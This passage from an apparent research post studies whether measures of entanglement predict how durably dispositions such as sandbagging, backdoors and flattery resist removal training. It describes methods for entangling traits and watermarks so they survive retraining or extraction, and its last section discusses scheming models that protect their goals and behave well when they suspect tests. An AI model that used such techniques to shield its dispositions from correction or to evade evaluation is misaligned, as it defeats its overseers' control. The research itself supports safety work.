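Gradients mattered most. Task vectors added very little, although other measures may already have supplied the information they contain. The best single predictor was the distance between the two models' gradients, which depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. The cosine of that angle had a much smaller weight. The most useful measures varied with the merging method, so the best predictor of durability may vary with the removal method too.

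Fisher information has done well in one comparison and badly in another. *MixSD* (2026), which proposes a way of teaching models new facts with less forgetting, compares the squared length of a weight change d with

R = (d′F̂d / ‖d‖²) / (tr(F̂) / n)

Here F̂ is a diagonal empirical Fisher matrix computed on capability benchmarks, and n is the number of weights. R is above 1 if the change falls mostly on weights to which the capabilities are more sensitive than average. In Qwen3 models of three sizes, the correlation with forgetting was 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for R, and 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 for squared length. Capability loss is proportional to the product of R and squared length, so the product is the natural next thing to test. Each correlation comes from about 40 checkpoints of one model, which is much weaker evidence than 40 independent models would give.

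The unfavourable result comes from *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), which studied 12 tasks in predicting chemical toxicity. Gradient similarity correlated at 0.65 with the observed relationships between tasks. Task2Vec, which describes each task by its Fisher information, correlated at 0.03 when it used a diagonal Fisher matrix and at −0.08 when it used a full one. According to the paper, Task2Vec was built for images and nobody had adapted it to molecules.

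Signed gradients also predict what a model will forget. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) took test questions whose gradients conflicted with the new training and ranked them by the strength of the conflict. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the third of the MMLU questions with the strongest conflict included 137 that the model forgot, compared with 4 in the third with the weakest conflict. The gap was smaller for medical questions, with 113 forgotten in the top third and 37 in the bottom third.

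Simple geometric measures have done less well. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* (2025) found that cosine similarities between task vectors were generally low and did not show how tasks were related. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) found that the geometry of a model's final-layer representations was a weak predictor of how much the model would forget, but that geometry describes the whole model rather than the overlap between two behaviours.

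*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) has the closest aim, as it studies whether entanglement governs how well removal works. It derives a trade-off for image generators between removing one concept robustly and preserving the others, and examines this trade-off in 13 unlearning methods. How severe the trade-off is depends on an entanglement coefficient. But the paper studies concepts rather than dispositions, and it uses only one coefficient, so it can't show which of several measures best predicts resistance.

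### Which measure for which training

The small-step calculations and the experiments on refusal, knowledge and backdoors suggest a different measure for each kind of training. The matches below are predictions that no experiment on dispositions has confirmed.

| Further training | Measure expected to predict best | What it should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Signed gradient of the disposition along the weight change | Whether the disposition fades or grows |
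| Untargeted | Disposition Fisher along the same weight change | How much the disposition is disturbed, in either direction |
| Targeted, by a trainer who protects capabilities | Minimum capability cost, or the loss that remains after ablation and retraining | How much capability the trainer has to give up |
| Targeted, by a trainer who doesn't | None of the five; the disposition's lead in log-probability and the length of its gradient | How many steps removal takes |

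For untargeted training, the sign matters most when a disposition appears on about half the prompts. If the disposition already appears on every prompt, the Fisher measure might predict resistance nearly as well without the sign.

For targeted removal, both recommended measures let the rest of the network compensate, just as a trainer would when trying to preserve the model's mathematical ability. The loss measured immediately after ablation doesn't account for this compensation, so it should predict resistance less well than the loss that remains after retraining.

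Feature overlap should be a weaker indicator, because two behaviours can use the same feature through different output pathways. In the models that Guo and colleagues studied, the internal refusal signal persisted after refusal behaviour collapsed, so a count of the features behind refusal might have changed little. Raw task-vector angles should also be weak indicators, because they don't account for how sensitive the model is to each weight.

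If raw angles predicted resistance better than minimum capability cost did, the most likely explanation would be that removal training moves the weights too far for the small-step formulas to apply.

### Setting up the study

The basic plan is to build a varied set of models, compute every measure on each, and only then start removal training:

1. Choose several families of behaviour, such as flattery, sandbagging, reward hacking, triggered phrases and bad advice.
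2. Implant each behaviour in several ways, with full fine-tuning, LoRA at different ranks, preference training and synthetic documents, and in more than one base model.
3. Compute all five measures, write down the predictions and freeze them.
4. Give every model the same removal recipes, with learning rates chosen beforehand on spare models that play no other part.
5. Repeat each removal run with the training examples in a different order.
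6. Predict the results for each family using a formula fitted only to the others.

Step 3 is a problem for the measures of exposure because they need the weight change from the untargeted training, and a measure that takes this change from the run it is meant to predict is not a prediction. The experimenter can instead train a clean copy of the model, without the disposition, on the harmless data, record how its weights change, and calculate what that change would do to the disposition in the implanted model. This works only if the two models' weights change in similar ways, which the experimenter can check with a few spare models.

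The outcome for untargeted training should be the behaviour rate after a fixed amount of training. For targeted removal, it should be the capability lost by the time the behaviour rate has fallen by a stated percentage.

Holding out whole families matters because random hold-outs can make a predictor look better than it is. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) predicts how well separately trained models can be aligned or merged. For comparison, it tried a regression that used only labels and sizes, such as each model's family and how it was trained. The regression scored 0.94 for alignment and 0.91 for merging when a random fifth of the data was held out. It scored only 0.46 and −0.54 when a whole training paradigm was held out, because it had mostly learned which groups did well. A durability study with random hold-outs could have the same problem. For example, a predictor could learn that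 backdoors with the deployment tag are fragile and then score well on another backdoor with the same tag.

The same paper compared activations on identical inputs using four standard formulas. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.82 for alignment and from 0.22 to 0.42 for merging, so an idea shouldn't be rejected because one formula fails. An experimenter who tests feature overlap should choose two or three formulas in advance and report the results from all of them.

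A measure also has to predict resistance better than what the experimenter already knows. The obvious baselines are whether the disposition was implanted with LoRA or full fine-tuning, how long that training lasted, its learning rate and the initial behaviour rate. Using LoRA made a large difference to how well the 15 Llama backdoors resisted removal, so any score that separates LoRA models from the rest would look like a good predictor. Another baseline is the disposition's initial lead in log-probability, which is easy to compute. It should be hard to beat, since the minimum capability loss grows with the square of the change that removal requires. It also varies among models that all misbehave on 100% of prompts.

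### How many models the study needs

A correlation from a small set of models can easily arise by chance. The smallest correlation that reaches the 5% level with N independent models is

r = t / √(t² + N − 2)

where t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. For 15 models, t is 2.16 and r is 0.51. Even a correlation just above that threshold would have a 95% confidence interval running from about 0 to 0.81.

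To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ at the 5% level, the experimenter needs about

N = [(1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(ρ)]² + 3

For ρ = 0.5 this gives 29 models. With 15 models, the chance of detecting that correlation is just under half. Significant estimates from a small study also tend to be too large, because with 15 models a true correlation of 0.3 reaches significance only if chance pushes the estimate above 0.51.

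Several features of this study raise the requirement:

- Testing five measures at the 5% level gives about a 23% chance that at least one useless measure looks significant, if the tests are independent. Testing each at the 1% level corrects for this, but raises the threshold for 15 models to 0.64 and the number needed for ρ = 0.5 to about 42.
- Controlling for the four baselines uses up four degrees of freedom. With 15 models, the correlation that remains after the controls has to exceed 0.60, and detecting a remaining correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level takes about 33 models.
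- Noise in the measurements weakens the correlation. If both the measure and the durability score have a reliability of 0.7 (the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement), a true correlation of 0.5 shows up as 0.35, and detecting that takes about 62 models. Repeating the removal runs and averaging the results is often cheaper than building more models.
- Similar models count for less than independent ones. Suppose 30 models come in 15 pairs, and the members of a pair have a correlation of 0.8 with each other in both the measure and the outcome. They are then worth about 18 independent models.

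Ranking the measures takes far more data than showing that one of them works. Suppose one measure has a true correlation of 0.6 with durability and another has 0.4. Telling them apart with 80% power would take roughly 130 models if the two measures have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and about 240 if they are uncorrelated. A study with 30 or 40 models could realistically show that one measure adds a lot of predictive power to the baselines, or that none does, but it could not rank all five.

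Some measures may also be too similar to tell apart in an experiment of any practical size. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, eight of the nine scores computed from the network of facts were highly correlated with the ninth and added little to it. The experimenter should first check the correlations among the five measures on spare models and drop any measure that duplicates another.

### When the measure and the outcome overlap

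The durability curve shows how much of a disposition remains at a given loss of capability. Several of the entanglement measures also depend on capability loss, so they could correlate with the curve even without any entanglement.

Suppose two models' dispositions both start at a behaviour rate of 100% and fade by one percentage point per training step, but the first model's mathematical ability is more fragile. Its mathematics score falls by 10% after 20 steps, while the second model's takes 60 steps to fall that far. At a 10% loss, the behaviour rate is 80% in the first model and 40% in the second, so the first disposition looks twice as durable. Ablation also lowers the first model's mathematics score more, whatever the experimenter deletes. The ablation measure therefore predicts which disposition will look more durable, but only because both measurements depend on how fragile each model's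 mathematical ability is.

The controlled experiment in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* avoids part of this problem because it computes its entanglement score from activations rather than from damage. However, the outcome it measures is still collateral damage.

The best remedy is to score durability in two ways. One score is the behaviour rate after a fixed amount of training, ignoring capability. The other is the capability lost in reaching a fixed reduction in the behaviour. If an ablation measure predicts only the second score, it is useful for forecasting how much capability removal will sacrifice, but it is not evidence that entanglement made the disposition persist. The experimenter can fix the amount of training by using the same number of steps and the same learning rate in every run, or by stopping each run when the model's answers on the removal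 data have changed by a set KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this divergence predicts forgetting better than the size of the weight change does.

Two further precautions reduce the shared part of the capability score. The experimenter can compute the measure on one set of skills, such as programming, and score the outcome on another, such as mathematics. They can also give a clean copy the same removal training and subtract the capability that copy loses. If the implanted model loses 12% of its mathematics and the clean copy loses 9%, only 3 points can be attributed to the disposition. In the example above, both fragile models would lose about the same amount, so the false correlation would disappear.

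### Changing entanglement on purpose

Even a correlation that survives these checks might be caused by something that varies along with entanglement. A stronger test is to make the same disposition more entangled in one copy of a model than in another, then train both copies in the same way.

In 2026 a researcher found a way to create and remove trait entanglement between dispositions. The method reverses the usual roles in LoRA training, since the adapter stays fixed and the base model changes:

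1. Train a small LoRA adapter that makes the model write in capital letters, then freeze it.
2. With the adapter attached, train the base weights on answers from a model that loves owls.
3. With the adapter detached, train the same weights on normal answers, alternating between small batches of the two kinds.
4. Discard the adapter.

The finished model, a Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, behaved normally by itself. But when the researcher got it to write in capitals by other means, such as steering its activations, showing it examples or training a new adapter, it tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. Only a system prompt instruction did not strongly increase the owl answers.

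The researcher then used a version of the model with 7 billion weights and an adapter trained on risky financial advice, which makes a model broadly misaligned. With a new adapter trained on the same financial data, the model produced owls 91.7% of the time. With adapters trained on two other sets of harmful advice, it produced them 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, so the love of owls had become attached at least partly to general misalignment, not just to finance.

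To weaken an existing link, the researcher trained an adapter on bad medical advice and taught the base model to give its original answers to non-medical prompts, both with and without the adapter attached. After five rounds with fresh adapters, training on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment 11% of the time instead of 26%. The rate of bad answers to medical questions fell less, from 56% to 46%. When the model was trained on bad financial advice, which the rounds had not included, broad misalignment fell from 50.9% to 26%, while the rate of bad financial answers stayed at about 90%.

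These experiments link one disposition to another, but the entanglement hypothesis is about dispositions and capabilities. The method could probably be adapted to test it. An experimenter could train an adapter that stops a model from flattering, freeze the adapter, and then train the base model to fail at mathematics whenever the adapter is attached. A second copy of the model would be trained to answer correctly with or without the adapter. Before any attempt to remove the flattery, both copies would flatter and do mathematics equally well, but training that reproduced the adapter's effect should damage the first copy's mathematics.

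The experimenter could then compute all five measures on both copies and put both through the same removal training. A measure that gives both copies the same score has failed to detect a dependence the experimenter built in. Extra damage to mathematics in the first copy would be expected, so it would be more informative to test whether a trainer who protects mathematics can find another way to stop the flattery, and whether flattery lasts longer in the first copy under untargeted training.

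### Entangled watermarks

The most direct evidence that engineered entanglement helps a behaviour survive comes from small classifiers. A watermark is a backdoor that a model's owner plants to recognise stolen copies. In model extraction, a thief trains a new model to imitate the original's answers to ordinary inputs. Ordinary watermarks tend not to survive extraction, because the thief never uses the trigger.

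Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, trained models to represent watermarked and ordinary inputs similarly. They gave the watermarked inputs a target label, such as the digit 7, and added a loss term that pulled the activations for these inputs towards those for genuine examples of that label. Using a separate similarity measure, they confirmed that the two sets of activations had moved closer. The table shows how often the watermark worked in the original model and in the extracted copy.

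| Data | Ordinary watermark, original → copy | Entangled watermark, original → copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% → 0.3% | 99.9% → 65.7% |
| Clothing | 98.8% → 9.0% | 87.8% → 58.1% |
| Spoken commands | 98.7% → 3.6% | 96.5% → 41.7% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 75.6% → 5.7% | 94.2% → 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.9% → 7.8% | 25.7% → 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 8.4% → 8.3% | 67.9% → 21.6% |

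(The rates are what remains after subtracting the rate in a model without a watermark.)

Entangled watermarks succeeded more often in the copy than ordinary ones in every comparison. In the last row, however, the ordinary watermark had barely worked in the original, and the entangled one lost more than two-thirds of its success. Its advantage there comes from a higher initial success rate rather than better survival, so the baselines have to include the initial behaviour rate. Entanglement also lowered the original models' accuracy, by 0.81 percentage points on average and by about 3 for the deeper network on clothing. Jia and colleagues found it especially hard to entangle watermarks in deeper networks of this type, whose shortcut connections between layers make the two kinds of input easier to keep apart.

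On two datasets, pruning a stolen copy of a model until its entangled watermark worked less than 20% of the time lowered the copy's accuracy by more than 40 points. The entanglement hypothesis predicts this difficulty for a trainer who wants to keep the capability. Pruning followed by fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between removing the watermark and preserving accuracy, but Jia and colleagues report that it was still ineffective.

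They also built a tiny network in which the watermark and the task share a neuron, but a copy trained on ordinary inputs still loses the watermark. The task is to answer 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1, for inputs between 0 and 1. The watermark is to answer 1 whenever x₂ is −1, which never occurs in ordinary data. The copy learned to answer 1 when 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ is above 1. Its neurons treat negative inputs as zero, so when x₂ is −1 the sum is at most 0.96 and the copy answers 0. Training on ordinary data constrains the shared neuron only for inputs between 0 and 1, and many settings of its weights fit those inputs without preserving the watermark.

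Sharing a component therefore protects a behaviour only if ordinary training keeps the component in the state the behaviour needs. Measuring how ordinary training changes the weights would show whether this condition holds, but counting shared neurons would not.

It is unclear how far the watermark results apply to fine-tuning a language model, because the thief trains a new network on the original's outputs, while a developer continues to train the original weights. The closest parallel is a developer who tries to remove a disposition by training a new model on the old one's harmless outputs.

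### Whether implanted behaviour resembles learned behaviour

A measure might work on model organisms and still fail on a disposition that arose by itself during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason for concern. It compared the activations of 33 model organisms before and after fine-tuning, using the first few words of random web pages as input. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web pages were unrelated to it. An AI investigator that could see these differences was more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details of the training as one that could only chat with the models.

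Narrow fine-tuning evidently left a constant bias that was active on almost any text. When the researchers removed this bias, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data but better on unrelated data. An ablation test of such a model could show negative entanglement, since removing part of what produces the disposition improves the model's performance elsewhere. The same result would be surprising for a habit that developed over months of varied training.

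The researchers suspect that the bias comes from overfitting to examples that all concern one subject, and they found that mixing in unrelated text removed most of it. In some cases, the mixing also made the model learn the intended behaviour less well. A durability study could train each organism with and without the mixing, and check whether a measure predicts resistance to removal equally well for both versions.

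In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues used seven training techniques to build 54 model organisms from two models with about a billion weights. One technique mixed the implanting examples into OLMo's usual preference training. How well interpretability tools worked depended strongly on the technique, and also on the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Differences in how strongly the organisms showed the behaviour did not fully explain this variation. A measure of shared features relies on the same kinds of tool, so a measure that works in a study with only one implanting technique might not work for others.

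The most convincing final test would use dispositions that nobody implanted on purpose, such as flattery in a released chat model. The experimenter would fit the prediction on model organisms and apply it once to the natural cases. Few developers publish checkpoints from before and after each training stage, so task vectors would often be unavailable, and there may be no copy without the disposition to compare against. Measures based on gradients, Fisher information or ablation need only the finished model and examples of the behaviour.

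### What persistence would say about scheming

Suppose a model keeps misbehaving after removal training, and the misbehaviour scores low on every measure of entanglement with the model's capabilities. The low scores make it more likely that the model is protecting its goal, but by less than it seems, because the measures can be wrong.

In the earlier example, misbehaviour survived training 90% of the time in a model that protects its goal. In a model that doesn't, it survived 60% of the time if it was entangled and 10% if it wasn't. If half of all dispositions are entangled, the overall survival rate without goal-protection is 35%, so survival multiplies the odds that the model protects its goal by 0.9/0.35, or about 2.6. If the measure gives a low score to 90% of unentangled dispositions and 30% of entangled ones, a disposition with a low score has a 25% chance of being entangled. Without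 goal-protection, it survives with probability 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225, so its survival multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.225 = 4. With a perfect measure, the factor would be 0.9/0.1 = 9.

These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out other explanations for durability, such as removal data that never triggered the misbehaviour. The experimenter has to rule out each one separately before concluding much from the factor.

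A more serious problem is that each measure needs examples in which the disposition is active, and a schemer that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would provide few of them. A gradient or ablation computed on the wrong examples describes some other behaviour, so the score could be low whether or not the real disposition is entangled. Scheming also requires a model to reason about its own training, so a schemer's goal may well depend on general reasoning and score high when measured correctly. In that case, a low score would be slight evidence against scheming.

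A high score would make survival weak evidence of goal-protection, but it would not clear the model.

Changing what the model believes about its situation would be a more direct test. An experimenter could give two copies of the model the same removal training, using prompts that suggest training to the first copy and ordinary use to the second. Goal-protection gives a reason to expect the misbehaviour to last longer in the first copy, while entanglement gives no particular reason to expect this. However, the model might respond to a cue only because it has learned to associate it with good behaviour, without planning to protect its goals. The experimenter would therefore need to vary the wording and include cues that require the model to work out that it is in training.
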